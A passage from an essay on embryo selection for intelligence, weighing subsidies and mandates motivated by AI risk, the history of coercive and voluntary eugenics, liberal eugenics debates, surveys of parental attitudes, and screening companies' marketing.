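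The objection about surgery is weaker when a couple have already chosen IVF. Janet Malek and Judith Daar, an American bioethicist and a law professor, proposed a legal duty only for such couples. First Things' *Reproductive Coercion and the New Eugenics*, which is hostile to the idea, quotes them as favoring a duty on IVF parents "to maximize the well-being of their future offspring by all reasonable means". Their reasons were the child's well-being, the child's self-determination, and less inequality. The liability they described was narrower than that duty. Parents might be held liable if they knew, or should have known, that they were at substantial risk of passing on a serious genetic disorder, skipped testing, and had a child who suffered grave harm.

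First Things predicts that such a duty would not stay confined to extreme conditions. The worry is reasonable, because a duty to "maximize" well-being has no natural limit and could easily come to include intelligence. The legal theory also has a deeper problem, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. If the parents had tested their embryos, they would have implanted a different one, and the child who is suing would never have been born. It is hard to call that child worse off unless life with the disease is worse than no life at all. A legislature could avoid this problem by punishing the failure to test, without claiming that the parents harmed anyone. But only IVF patients would be punished, and a couple with the same genes who conceived at home would face no penalty. Some carriers might avoid IVF for that reason, which would put their children at greater risk.

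### Catastrophe as a reason for compulsion

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (who also favors wide access to screening) come closest to arguing that existential risk justifies compulsory enhancement. They make their argument in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008) and in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

Persson and Savulescu observe that it is much easier to do great harm than to do equally great good. One person with a weapon can kill many strangers in minutes, but hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save as many so quickly. As science advances, small groups steadily gain more destructive power, and among billions of people a few will want to use it. Human moral instincts, which evolved in small communities, make people care about their neighbors and neglect strangers and the distant future. Persson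 and Savulescu conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, by drugs or genetic means if research makes that possible. They add that it should probably be compulsory, like education or fluoride in drinking water, because the people who need it most are the least likely to volunteer.

This reasoning counts against raising intelligence alone. Persson and Savulescu warn that cognitive enhancement would speed up the science that makes mass killing easier, which they see as a reason not to support it without moral enhancement. They leave open whether the benefits of cognitive enhancement outweigh that reason.

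John Harris, a philosopher who strongly favors enhancement, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He thinks that making people unable to do wrong would take away the freedom that gives good conduct its value, and borrows Milton's phrase "free to fall". He also doubts that strengthening an emotion such as sympathy can improve morality, because strong feelings are sometimes the wrong response. In his view, much prejudice rests on false beliefs, which education and clearer thinking can correct. He therefore considers better reasoning a kind of moral enhancement and sees no need to hold it back.

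Persson and Savulescu answer that a kind person is no less free than a cruel one, since kindness only changes which reasons move someone. They would also accept some loss of freedom to prevent the end of civilization. Their argument about freedom is the stronger one, provided that the treatment changes motives and does not simply block certain actions. Harris's confidence in reasoning is harder to accept, because plenty of clever people have done terrible things while their factual beliefs were correct. But neither side solves a practical problem with the proposal. Anyone planning mass murder would try hard to avoid the treatment, and a program that missed those people would burden billions of others for little benefit.

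The two kinds of risk also differ in whose behavior matters. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that depend on the weakest contribution from those that depend on the best. A sea wall around an island protects everyone only as well as its lowest section, so every landowner has to build, while a cure for a disease needs just one successful laboratory. Persson and Savulescu's problem is like the sea wall because a single murderer with the right weapon can cause a catastrophe, so they want everyone to take part. Solving alignment is more like finding a cure. One group with the right theory could be enough, so making millions of unwilling families take part adds little.

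Part of the AI problem resembles the sea wall, because a single reckless company could build a lethal AGI. But a government that wants to stop reckless companies can regulate them directly, since there are a few dozen of them and they already exist.

No writer discussed here who defends or explores compulsion wants to force parents to select for intelligence to reduce AI risk. Fox regards compulsion as an absurd result, Malek and Daar write about serious disease, and Persson and Savulescu distrust intelligence without morality. Nor does any prominent writer who connects enhancement with AI call for such a law. Benson-Tilsen would forbid compulsion, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention subsidy as a possibility but not compulsion. The LessWrong supporter who compares selection to public schools thinks parents might one day have a moral duty to select, like the duty to give to effective charities,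 but defends their legal right not to do either. A 2018 article, republished in part by the Genetic Literacy Project, recommends repeated embryo selection as protection against human extinction and also presents the method as respecting people's autonomy. The question of a mandate arises because someone else might think the stakes these writers describe are high enough to justify force.

### A test of necessity

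If AI is as dangerous as proponents of the AI-risk argument believe, the unpleasantness of incentives and mandates is not enough reason to reject them. Governments conscript soldiers and quarantine the sick in emergencies, but they are expected to show that nothing milder would have worked. An enhancement policy would likewise have to add able people whom a less intrusive policy could not, and those people would have to grow up in time to help.

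An untargeted subsidy fails this test today, because research funding does more for the AI-risk plan and requires nothing from parents. It could pass once a strong technique existed. The technique may be very expensive at first, which would keep most families from using it. With a gain of 3 SDs, the 18,000 voluntary births in the earlier example would produce about one person above 7 SDs every two years. If public money raised the number of births to 180,000, or 5% of the American total, there would be about six such people a year. Probably no policy with less state involvement would increase uptake so much so quickly.

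Targeting has a stronger case because it would save money, but it would add no able people that an open subsidy could not. After allowing for the smaller spread among the recruited couples' children, a program that drew its 18,000 couples from the top ninth of families would produce about five people a year above 7 SDs, nine times as many as the untargeted version. Those five would come from the kind of families who would use an open program anyway. An untargeted subsidy that reached nine times as many couples, about 4.5% of births, would also produce about five, without ranking parents. The saving matters if each birth costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a state facing extinction could presumably find the money, and Singapore's experience suggests that ranking parents would do serious political damage.

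A mandate for IVF patients alone would do little with today's technique. It would produce 23 children a year with IQs above 160, the same number as free screening if everyone accepted it. Doubling the gain to 1 SD would produce 24 from the 18,000 volunteers. A universal mandate with the strong technique would do far more, producing about 114 people a year above 7 SDs. Raising the technique's gain from 3 SDs to about 4.5 would produce the same number from volunteers.

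Timing is an even stronger argument against compulsion. No decent government could force parents to use a strong technique before there was good evidence that the children would grow into healthy adults, and getting that evidence would take at least twenty years from the first births. If those births came in the 2030s, a mandate could not begin before the 2050s. The first children born under it would start research in the 2070s, two decades after the children of parents who volunteered. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is about an 8% chance that it will not have arrived by 2075.

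A mandate would look more useful if hardly anyone volunteered. With only 1,800 births a year and a gain of 3 SDs, a person more than 7 SDs above the mean would appear about once every 18 years. But the government would first have to find out why parents were refusing. If the reason was cost, it could pay more. If parents thought the technique unsafe or did not want a child so unlike themselves, a mandate would force them to take a risk with their own children that they had considered and rejected.

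## What historical eugenics did, with and without force

Nobody forces American parents to select embryos, and defenders of the practice often call this its main difference from past eugenics. That defense works only if force was what made eugenics wrong.

The historian Paul (2001), in *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics*, observes that enthusiasts and critics of genetic engineering tell nearly the same story about eugenics, with Nazis as the main actors and compulsory sterilization as the typical policy. Enthusiasts can use it to argue that a free market in genes has nothing in common with those programs and that governments should stay out. Critics want to discredit the new techniques by association, although a story about the evils of state interference is an odd argument for the regulation many of them want. Paul objects that the story leaves out the part of the movement that relied on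 encouragement and choice.

### Sterilization by law

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilization law in 1907. Virginia passed one in 1924, after 15 other states (Anomaly 2018, *Defending eugenics*).

Virginia's officials then arranged a test case. They chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, and described her, her mother and her baby daughter Vivian as "feeble-minded". In practice, that label covered poverty and unmarried motherhood as well as intellectual disability. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the state. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered cutting the Fallopian tubes. He cited a case that had upheld a five-dollar fine for refusing a smallpox vaccine. The evidence about the family was flimsy, and Vivian later made her school's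 honor roll. The Court has never overruled the decision.

By the late 1970s, about 30 states had sterilized more than 60,000 people, roughly a third of them in California. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that doctors there often sterilized prisoners, patients in mental institutions and women whom officials considered bad mothers. Many eugenicists thought poverty, vagrancy and prostitution were genetic traits.

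Germany adopted its Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring in July 1933, less than six months after Hitler became chancellor. The law listed nine conditions as grounds for sterilization, including schizophrenia, hereditary deafness and severe alcoholism. Special courts of one judge and two doctors decided each case, and the police could bring in anyone who refused to be sterilized. By 1945 German doctors had sterilized about 400,000 people, more than six times the American total in about a sixth of the time. In 1939 the regime began murdering disabled patients, and some of that program's staff later ran death camps.

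### Signed consent in Sweden

Denmark passed a sterilization law in 1929, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1934. All three were democracies, and in Sweden the Social Democrats were building a welfare state at the same time. Cavaliere (2019), in *The problem with reproductive freedom*, says eugenics took many forms, including socialist parties' attempts to reorganize welfare by limiting some groups' procreation.

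Swedish doctors sterilized about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, more than 90% of them women. The law allowed sterilization without consent for people the authorities judged incapable of giving it. Everyone else had to sign an application, but officials could make the signature a condition of leaving an institution, having an abortion or receiving certain benefits. Many of the 63,000 wanted the operation, often because they already had several children. A government inquiry estimated in 2000 that the authorities had forced about 21,000 people and pressured another 6,000 into applying. Even counting only these people, Sweden's sterilization rate per inhabitant was several times that of the United States.

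The signed forms make these cases harder to classify than Carrie Buck's. As with Norplant, much depends on what a woman loses by refusing. If the state has no good reason to confine her, making sterilization a condition of release is a threat. Making it a condition of a benefit that nobody owes her is closer to an offer, though a poor woman may be unable to refuse it.

### Dowries, medals and birth control

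Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, thought it far more important for the ablest people to have more children than for the least able to have fewer. Paul describes Galton's proposals, which included voluntary incentives such as dowries for gifted young women and attractive houses at low rents for "exceptionally promising young couples". Galton also hoped that eugenics would become a new religion, so that people would want to marry well.

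The Fitter Families contests applied a similar idea at American agricultural fairs, starting in Kansas in 1920, with judging that resembled the fairs' livestock judging. Families entered voluntarily, gave their medical histories, took physical and mental tests, and received grades. Those with a B+ or better won a bronze medal with a line from the Psalms, "Yea, I have a goodly heritage."

Some eugenicists also used voluntary means to reduce births. They noticed that middle-class women already had contraceptives and assumed that poor women, whom they considered genetically inferior, would have fewer children if they had them too. According to *Looking into the shadow* (Cavaliere, 2018), American eugenicists allied with feminists such as Margaret Sanger, the founder of Planned Parenthood, and lent the birth control movement scientific authority. Their support helped poor women get contraceptives,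 which many of them badly wanted.

### Muller's germinal choice and Graham's sperm bank

The geneticist Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for showing that X-rays cause mutations, spent decades on the idea of improving humanity through sperm donation. In *Out of the Night* (1935), he proposed inseminating large numbers of women with the sperm of men outstanding in intellect and fellow feeling. He thought women would be proud to take part. Like some people who worry about AI today, he feared that humanity's problems were outgrowing its abilities. He cared even more about cooperation than about intelligence, because he thought that if knowledge grew without stronger social feeling, the result would be disaster.

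Muller expected that a considerable part of the next generation could stand halfway between the present average and the greatest living men, and that the number of people of great, though not supreme, ability would then rise several hundredfold. On his assumptions, the arithmetic is about right. If the greatest men are 4 standard deviations (SDs) above average, halfway is 2 SDs, and a shift of 2 SDs multiplies the number of people above 3.5 SDs by about 290. But a father passes on only the genetic part of his advantage. If half of his advantage is genetic, the shift is 1 SD and the multiple falls to about 27.

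Muller's later version, which he called germinal choice, left the decision to couples. Indiana University's *About Hermann J. Muller* describes it as a right to choose the genes one wants for one's children, through adoption, artificial insemination, donor eggs or other technologies. It is close to Benson-Tilsen's genomic liberty, which came about half a century later. Muller also stopped dividing humanity into better and worse groups, telling American geneticists in a 1949 address that "we are all fellow mutants together". He warned them that harmful mutations were building up in everyone, and he hoped that the people who carried the most would choose not to have children.

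Robert Graham, who had made a fortune from shatterproof eyeglass lenses, put germinal choice into practice after Muller's death. In 1978 he created the Repository for Germinal Choice, a California sperm bank intended to collect sperm from Nobel laureates. Most of them declined, so the bank turned to other successful men. Women chose a donor from a catalogue, and more than 200 children were born before the bank closed in 1999, none of them conceived with a Nobel laureate's sperm. Ordinary sperm banks now routinely let customers choose donors by education and looks.

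### Who backed both kinds of measure

The voluntary and compulsory measures often had the same supporters. Galton preferred dowries, but he also wrote in his 1908 memoirs that "stern compulsion" should keep people with serious mental illness, "feeble-mindedness" or habitual criminality from having children freely. The American Eugenics Society sponsored Fitter Families contests and also campaigned for sterilization laws. It used one exhibit to show families which births the country supposedly needed to prevent. A light flashed every 48 seconds for the birth of a person who would never develop beyond the mental age of eight, and another flashed only every seven and a half minutes for the birth of a "high grade person".

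Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office promoted both force and rewards. He wrote the model sterilization law on which Virginia based its own, and gave evidence against Carrie Buck without ever meeting her. In the late 1930s he became the first president of the Pioneer Fund, which offered money for the education of additional children born to military pilots who already had large families. Nazi Germany also combined the two. From 1933 it lent money to newlyweds who passed a medical and racial examination, and canceled a quarter of the debt for each child they had.

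But some eugenicists rejected compulsion, and a few attacked the people who practiced it. Carlson (2009) writes in *Hermann Joseph Muller* that Charles Davenport, Laughlin's superior, tried to keep Muller from speaking at a eugenics congress in New York in 1932. Muller spoke anyway and denounced the American movement for its racism, sexism and false elitism, and for its confidence that social traits were mostly inborn. In the 1920s he had studied identical twins raised apart and concluded that science knew very little about the genes behind human behavior. He argued at the congress that economic inequality made it impossible to tell who had good genes.

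Britain's Eugenics Society campaigned in the 1930s to legalize voluntary sterilization. The Labour movement suspected that the working class would be the target, and Parliament never passed such a law. Eugenic persuasion therefore did not always lead to forced surgery. But British eugenics still involved force, because eugenicists had earlier helped to pass the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, under which the authorities confined thousands of people in institutions.

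Graham's sperm bank never forced anyone either. Its best-known donor, the Nobel laureate physicist William Shockley, also suggested paying people with low IQs to accept sterilization, at $1,000 for each point below 100. This would have been a targeted incentive, much like Singapore's payment to poor mothers.

### Four accounts of what was wrong

*From Chance to Choice* (2000), by Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, is the fullest philosophical treatment of what was wrong with eugenics. It examines five possible answers: eugenics improved health by replacing people instead of treating them, it used force, it let the state take over a private matter, it imposed a single standard of a good human being, and it placed the burdens on people who gained nothing. Wikler later argued in a lecture, according to a news report republished by IATP, that public support for prenatal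 screening already contradicts the first objection.

The table shows whether each account gives a reason to condemn each of the historical cases.

| Case | Force | State control | Single standard | Unfair costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sterilization laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German law of 1933 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swedish consent under pressure | If a threat counts as force | Yes | Partly | Yes |
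| Galton's dowries and cheap houses | No | Only if the state paid | Yes | Hardly |
| Fitter Families contests | No | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Birth control for the poor | No | No | In its eugenic motive | No |
| Graham's sperm bank | No | No | In the choice of donors | No |

Most defenders of reproductive technology object to eugenics mainly because it used force. Cavaliere finds that both sides condemn coercion, but that critics of the technology usually care more about the discriminatory attitudes behind eugenics and the aim of perfecting people. The use of force is enough to condemn what Virginia did to Carrie Buck, without any theory of which traits are good. But an objection to force gives no reason to oppose a medal for human pedigree, Shockley's payments or Singapore's school places for graduates' children.

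State control covers more cases, because it includes Sweden regardless of what counts as a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best case for this account in *Icarus* (1924). He predicted that governments would begin by sterilizing the "feeble-minded" and then sterilize rebels too, treating opposition to the state as proof of imbecility. He also predicted that if governments learned to breed for desirable traits, officials would choose obedience over the qualities scientists had in mind. Part of this came true within ten years, when German courts began to order sterilization for "moral feeble-mindedness", a diagnosis that could rest on little more than an unconventional life.

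Much of the American movement was private, which weakens this account. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private foundation, paid for Laughlin's office, and a private society ran the campaign at the fairs. Without them, the states might have had fewer laws to enforce. The account is also too broad if it means that the state should have nothing to do with reproduction, since governments pay for contraception and prenatal tests that most people want. In the same lecture, Wikler was not convinced by any of the arguments for keeping the state out entirely.

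People who object to the medals are probably objecting to the use of a single standard. *Rationalizing Eugenics*, in First Things, makes a strong version of this objection, arguing that eugenics was bad because it claimed a right to declare some human beings inferior, and that the oppression followed from that claim. Wikler and Palmer's *Neo-eugenics and disability rights in philosophical perspective* (1992) more mildly accuses eugenicists of "hubris" for claiming to know what kinds of people ought to populate the earth. Benson-Tilsen's own theory of eugenics is similar, and it covers Galton, the fairs and Muller's list of admirable men.

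However, this account can easily be applied too broadly, because every hospital assumes that health is better than disease. Wikler and Palmer note that a disease can be undesirable without the person who has it being undesirable. Fitter Families graded people, which a vaccine campaign does not do. The account also fits some of the sterilizations imperfectly. Swedish officials often argued that a woman could not look after children, whatever genes she might pass on, so they were judging her by her ability as a parent and the public expense.

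Buchanan and his co-authors favor the account based on unfair burdens. In the passages that Cavaliere quotes, they write that "the social goal is not automatically suspect", and they ask who would benefit from eugenics and who would bear the burdens. Eugenicists promised a large benefit to humanity as a whole, but the people who underwent surgery, were confined and sometimes lost their lives came from the poor, disabled and minority groups whose genes the movement did not want. Newson (2002), in *From chance to choice*, a review of the book, sums up its view of the wrong differently, as broadly a denial of freedom. The two readings are compatible, because eugenicists nearly always restricted the freedom of people other than themselves.

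This account explains why the sterilization laws were unjust even on the eugenicists' own assumptions. If degeneration had been a real threat, fairness would still have required them to share the burden of stopping it. But the account gives little reason to object to the fairs or Graham's bank, where people chose to take part and put little burden on anyone else. Taken alone, it would also understate what is wrong with compulsion. A government that made every couple, rich or poor, use embryo selection might spread the burden quite fairly, so the objection would have to be to the use of force.

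Force accounts for the worst of what eugenicists did, but not for the whole movement. Many of its ideas about which people the world needed more of were already fully present in programs that compelled no one, and in America the same organizations taught those ideas at fairs and wrote them into law. Parents who choose freely avoid the wrong done to Carrie Buck, but free choice alone does not avoid everything that people have found objectionable in Galton or the medals.

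### The defense of a redefined eugenics

Some philosophers accept this but reply that what remains isn't bad enough to matter. Anomaly, who has since worked for the embryo-screening company Herasight, defines eugenics as any attempt to use reproduction "to produce people with traits that enable them to thrive". He calls the Nazi programs morally abhorrent, but he thinks the moral principles of eugenics were sound. In his view, people who rejected it after the war were mostly rejecting its factual claims about genetics and about what officials could be trusted to judge.

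He finds four such principles even in *Buck v. Bell*. The state may sometimes restrict people who cannot make competent choices and are at risk of serious harm. It may restrict people who endanger others. It may require cooperation when each person has a reason to do something that leaves most people worse off. In all these cases, it should use as little force and cause as little pain as it can. Most people would accept these principles for quarantine or taxes. But they do little to justify the decision, because their results depend on who applies them, and Virginia's officials and eight Supreme Court justices saw incompetence and danger without good evidence of either.

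In *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* (2021), Veit, Anomaly and colleagues, including Peter Singer and Nicholas Agar, argue that the word has become a substitute for argument. They write that eugenics always had some advocates who wanted no role for the state and others who wanted only information and subsidies. On a broad definition, they argue, anyone who accepts prenatal testing, or thinks a woman may consider genes when she picks a sperm donor, is a eugenicist. They cite the historian Daniel Kevles, who holds that subsidized contraception and genetic counseling are eugenic policies if they affect the gene pool, whatever their purpose. They consider eugenics morally problematic because it includes both good and bad practices, but they don't think it is wrong in itself, the way slavery is. Some people compare cochlear implants to genocide because the implants reduce the number of deaf people,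 and the paper quotes Singer's reply that the implants have no victims.

Much the same is true of a couple who chose a donor from Graham's catalogue. They bore the consequences of their own choice and applied their own standard, even if Graham had drawn up the list. Wikler and Palmer point out that people with a hereditary condition may take such choices as a judgment on themselves, and that "some messages can be received even if they are not sent". That harm is real, and it gives doctors and companies a reason to watch what they say. But it seems too small and indirect to justify forbidding the choice, particularly since a couple's decision not to have children at all could send the same message. I therefore think the defenders are right about private choices.

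Their case is weaker on policy. Most of what Anomaly recommends is mild: free contraception, publicly funded genetic tests, and fewer barriers to beneficial enhancements once they are safe and affordable. He doubts that paying able people to have children would work, because they mostly have few children for lack of time, not money. But he also sees reasons in principle to pay some people not to reproduce and to require a license for parenthood, which the state might enforce with fines. He worries about corrupt officials and black markets for pregnancy, and concedes that he may be wrong about any of these measures. A fine for having a child without a license would be force, applied by the state according to an official standard of a fit parent. It would fall hardest on the poor, and all four accounts condemn it.

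## Liberal eugenics and the pressures on private choice

Private choice avoids the worst features of the old eugenics only if parents really choose freely. Nicholas Agar, the philosopher who coined the term "liberal eugenics" in 1998, thought a state could ensure this mainly by staying neutral. His critics reply that parents also face pressure from relatives, rivals, sellers and doctors, and that a neutral state may do little to protect them from it.

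### Agar's case for parental choice

Agar starts from the fact that people disagree about what makes a life good. A government that favored certain genetic traits would be taking sides in that disagreement, as the eugenicists did. He therefore wants the state to encourage many kinds of enhancement technology, tell parents what each can do, and let them choose by their own values. Agar sums up what is new in this approach as "state neutrality about the good life", a phrase quoted in Fowler's *In Defence of State Directed Enhancement*.

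Neutrality explains why the state should not choose children's traits. To explain why parents may, Agar's 2004 book compares genes with upbringing. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he proposes a "nurture principle", under which parents who may produce a trait by changing a child's environment may also produce it by changing the child's genes. If parents may give a child music lessons, they may also give the child genes for musical talent. His "nature principle" holds that parents who may leave a genetic trait unchanged may also introduce it. Nobody thinks that doctors should treat a child for being naturally clever, so under this principle parents may aim for a clever child.

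Parental freedom has limits in this theory because the child has to live with the result. Agar first based the limit on the work of John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst off. Parents could make only changes that improved the child's prospects in every kind of life the child might later choose, above all the one with the worst prospects. Sparrow (2010) explains in *Liberalism and Eugenics* that parents can influence a child's abilities but cannot reliably determine what the child will want to do with them. Being 7 feet 2 inches tall is a great advantage to a boy who wants to play professional basketball but a disaster for one who wants to be a jockey. Parents who care about their child should therefore avoid changes that suit only one kind of life, and their caution would also preserve variety in society.

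The 2004 book sets a looser standard. Parents may not reduce a child's "real freedom", the range of things the child will be able to do and be. They also may not make choices that add to unjust prejudice, such as selecting for light skin where this would make life harder for racial minorities. Choosing an embryo for its predicted IQ easily meets this standard. It might not have met the earlier one, because intelligence consists of several abilities, such as memory and speed of perception, and a gain in one may come at the expense of another.

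### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow argues that nobody can draw such limits without judging which lives are better, because almost any genetic change makes some acceptable way of life harder. Some deaf people, for example, belong to a community with its own language and institutions and do not want to hear, though preventing deafness may seem an obvious benefit. Even perfect health could disappoint someone who believes that the best life involves fortitude and sacrifice.

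If no change is neutral, liberals have to decide whose values will count. If they let parents act on any values they like, some will make choices that most people find repugnant. In 2002 an American couple became famous for seeking a sperm donor with a family history of deafness, to improve their chances of having a deaf child. Most parents, though, will probably choose whatever their society already rewards, so children will become more alike. If the state instead steps in to protect the children, officials will have to decide which lives are worth protecting, and they will refuse the technology to parents with unorthodox ideas. Sparrow thinks this would look too much like the old eugenics.

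He advises liberals to let parents choose freely and to admit the drawbacks. He expects this to lead to eugenics in the long run anyway, "if not by the state, then by public opinion and market forces".

Fowler replies most directly, arguing that state judgment was never the problem. He imagines Freedonia, a democracy whose former fascist rulers taught racism in compulsory schools. Its citizens now educate their children at home, some of them very badly, and reformers propose a national school system. Objecting that the fascists also ran schools would be silly, because the new schools would teach tolerance and true science. He reasons the same way about enhancement. He would have the state pay for some techniques, ban others and make a few compulsory, to help children become tolerant adults who can think for themselves.

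This shows that a state doesn't become eugenicist just by having a view about what is good for children. But it assumes that the officials hold the right view, and the officials who sterilized Carrie Buck were also confident that they did. Voters can replace a bad curriculum, and its pupils can later learn what it got wrong, but nobody can go back and change the genes an adult was born with. Fowler also limits his argument to enhancing children who already exist, so it doesn't cover embryo selection.

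A more modest reply, which Agar suggested in correspondence with Sparrow, works better. Parents owe their children a basic minimum of genetic advantages, as they owe them a basic education, and everything above it is optional. The state would have to judge that some lives are too restricted, as courts already do in cases of neglect, but it would not have to rank the rest. Sparrow answers that this abandons Agar's original rule and leaves him to explain why chosen genes should face a stricter test than natural ones. That is a fair criticism of the original theory, but a liberal can adopt the minimum and drop the rule. Genomic liberty, with its short list of exceptions, is close to such a policy.

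The dilemma remains for cases near the minimum. A government takes a side whatever it decides about deliberately choosing a deaf child, but it can stay neutral on a choice between two healthy embryos with predicted IQs of 103 and 110. The minimum does not address Sparrow's other worry, that parents who are legally free to choose will all be pushed in the same direction.

### Expectation and blame

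A test that lets parents avoid an outcome also makes them responsible for it. Rodríguez López (2024), in *Liberal eugenics, coercion and social pressure*, observes that fifty years ago people would have blamed a child's serious genetic disease on bad luck. Today people may well hold the parents responsible if a test could have prevented the disease, and she thinks they would be right to do so. The same could happen with intelligence. Fechtel describes prospective parents who wonder whether they are doing everything they should for a child they have not yet conceived.

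The best evidence on how much other people's behavior matters comes from *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan and colleagues, 2023), the *Science* paper that also supplied the figures on elite universities. Its January 2022 survey covered 6,823 people chosen to represent the American public. Each person answered questions about one of three services, assigned at random: polygenic embryo screening, embryo editing, or a preparation course for the SAT, the college admissions test. They were asked whether the service was morally acceptable and how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to use it to improve their child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges.

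Meyer and colleagues told all participants to assume that the service was free and would raise that chance from 3% to 5%. For the genetic services, participants also had to assume that the procedure was safe and that they were already using IVF. Half of the participants read that 10% of people in their position used the service, and the rest read that 90% did.

Of the people asked about embryo screening, 58% had no moral objection to it, compared with 41% for editing and 76% for the SAT course. People put their own likelihood of using screening at 43% on average, and 38% of them put it above 50%. The average was 48% among people under 35, who are the most likely to face the choice.

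People who read that 90% of others used screening reported willingness 5 percentage points higher than people who read that 10% did. The effect was real but too small to cause a runaway rise in use on its own. Each extra point of use by others adds about 0.06 points to a person's willingness. If a price cut raised use by 10 points, imitation would add about 0.6 of a point, imitation of those imitators would add 0.04, and the total would settle at about 10.7. But a sentence about strangers in a questionnaire has much less influence than a sister's remark or the example of every other couple at a birth class, so the true effect could be considerably larger.

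### Surveys since then

Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, asked 1,438 Singaporeans nearly the same questions in October 2023. Singapore does not permit polygenic embryo screening, but the respondents were more willing to use it than Americans were.

| Service | Average likelihood of use, US | Average likelihood of use, Singapore | Likelihood above 50%, US | Likelihood above 50%, Singapore |
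|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo screening | 43% | 57% | 38% | 58% |
| Embryo editing | 34% | 48% | 28% | 47% |
| Test preparation course | 69% | 71% | 68% | 78% |

The gap for screening may be slightly larger than it looks, because Haining and colleagues told all respondents that only 10% of people used the service. They attribute the gap mainly to Singapore's competitive attitude to education. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since the two countries' average answers about test preparation differ by only 2 points.

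Opinion is less favorable elsewhere. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* (2026) reports that about 55% of the Muslim undergraduates surveyed rejected polygenic embryo screening and 20.5% accepted it. In the United States, four in five respondents to a YouGov poll had at least some concerns about how people could use embryo screening, according to *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) from EPPC, a conservative policy group that wants Congress to ban or restrict such tests. Respondents with "some concerns" might still want to use the tests.

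The way researchers ask also affects the answers. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, found that fewer Americans approved of the screening, and more were unsure, when they read about possible harms before giving their opinion. In the same research, about three quarters supported screening for health conditions, but Harvard Medical School reports that only about a third approved of using it to predict traits unrelated to disease.

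A study published in August 2026 suggests that this last distinction matters less once parents have the test results. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes how Edmond Awad and colleagues divided 1,467 American adults into two groups. In the first group, 79% were willing to test embryos for heart disease and 65% for low IQ. The second group received test results for pairs of embryos and had to choose between them. An above-average risk of heart disease made people 40 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo, and an above-average chance of low IQ made them 32 points less likely. For impaired vision, a medical condition, the drop was only 19 points. A sample of 623 people in China showed the same pattern.

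All these choices were hypothetical, and the Awad study presented every prediction as equally clear, which makes the IQ score look more reliable than it is. Awad's team also asked about avoiding low IQ, which sounds more medical than seeking high IQ. Still, the results suggest that many parents who would not have asked for an IQ score would use one if it came with the rest of the report.

### A race between two families

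In a positional race, parents compete for a trait that benefits their child by giving them more of it than others have. Suppose families A and B both use IVF, and their children will later compete for a single place worth $100,000, which goes to the child with the higher IQ. Without embryo selection, each child has an even chance. If only one family selects and gains 7 IQ points, its child's chance rises to about 63%. Selection costs $6,000. The table gives each family's expected result in thousands of dollars.

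| | B does not select | B selects |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not select** | A 50, B 50 | A 37, B 57 |
| **A selects** | A 57, B 37 | A 44, B 44 |

A is better off selecting if B does not select (57 against 50) and also if B does (44 against 37). B faces the same figures, so both families select. The children's chances are then even again, and each family has lost $6,000. Both would prefer that neither had started, but a family that stopped alone would be even worse off.

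Now suppose that 7 extra IQ points are also worth $10,000 to a child regardless of what other children have. Both families still select, but each ends with 54 instead of 50, so the race leaves both better off. In general, if the place is worth V, selection costs c, and the child's own benefit is b, a family selects when

0.13V + b > c

Here 0.13 is how much selecting raises a family's chance of winning. The race is wasteful if families select even though b is less than c.

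For height, b is probably close to zero, or negative if very tall people have more health problems. But intelligence helps people understand a contract or manage an illness however clever their neighbors are. In a passage that Fowler quotes, Agar adds that many competitions reward more than just the winner. Someone a little less clever than the top candidate may miss the best job and still find a good one. Other people also benefit if a clever child grows up to cure a disease.

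Fowler thinks that Agar gives too little weight to those who lose out. Even when intelligence is good in itself, one child's gain lowers another's rank. In both versions of the example, a family that refuses while the other selects falls from 50 to 37. Fowler would prefer to raise everyone equally, with public money if possible, and to ban enhancements that the state could not provide for all. A ban would protect the refusing family from its $13,000 loss, but it would also deny every child the $10,000 benefit.

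The extent to which intelligence is a positional good depends on what parents want it for. Meyer and colleagues asked about admission to a top-100 college. For that purpose, intelligence is almost entirely positional, because those colleges would still admit about 3% of students if every family used screening. The high figure for SAT courses shows how readily people join such a competition when it doesn't involve genes.

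### What sellers add

Companies gain when parents feel they are already in a race. Nucleus's subway campaign also used the slogan "Have your best baby". Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* (2025) quotes the company's founder, Kian Sadeghi, as saying that "best" refers to reducing the risk of disease. But the campaign promised a smarter or a taller baby, which is harder to explain as reducing disease risk.

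Sellers can also choose the figure that sounds most impressive. An improvement from 3% to 5% is a gain of two percentage points, but an advertiser could truthfully call it a 67% better chance. Meyer and colleagues want companies to state the absolute gain, and they urge the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to make sure customers are properly told what to expect. The FTC already tells businesses, in its general guidance, not to make claims about DNA products without a reasonable scientific basis.

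Truth in Advertising's *Petersen et al. v. Natera, Inc* summarizes a pending American lawsuit over similar claims about an older kind of embryo test. The suit accuses a company of falsely promising that counting an embryo's chromosomes improves the odds of a healthy pregnancy. IQ predictions take far longer to check, and one child's result proves very little, so companies that exaggerate will be slow to lose customers. Strict advertising rules would restrict sellers without limiting any parent's choice.

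### When a test becomes routine

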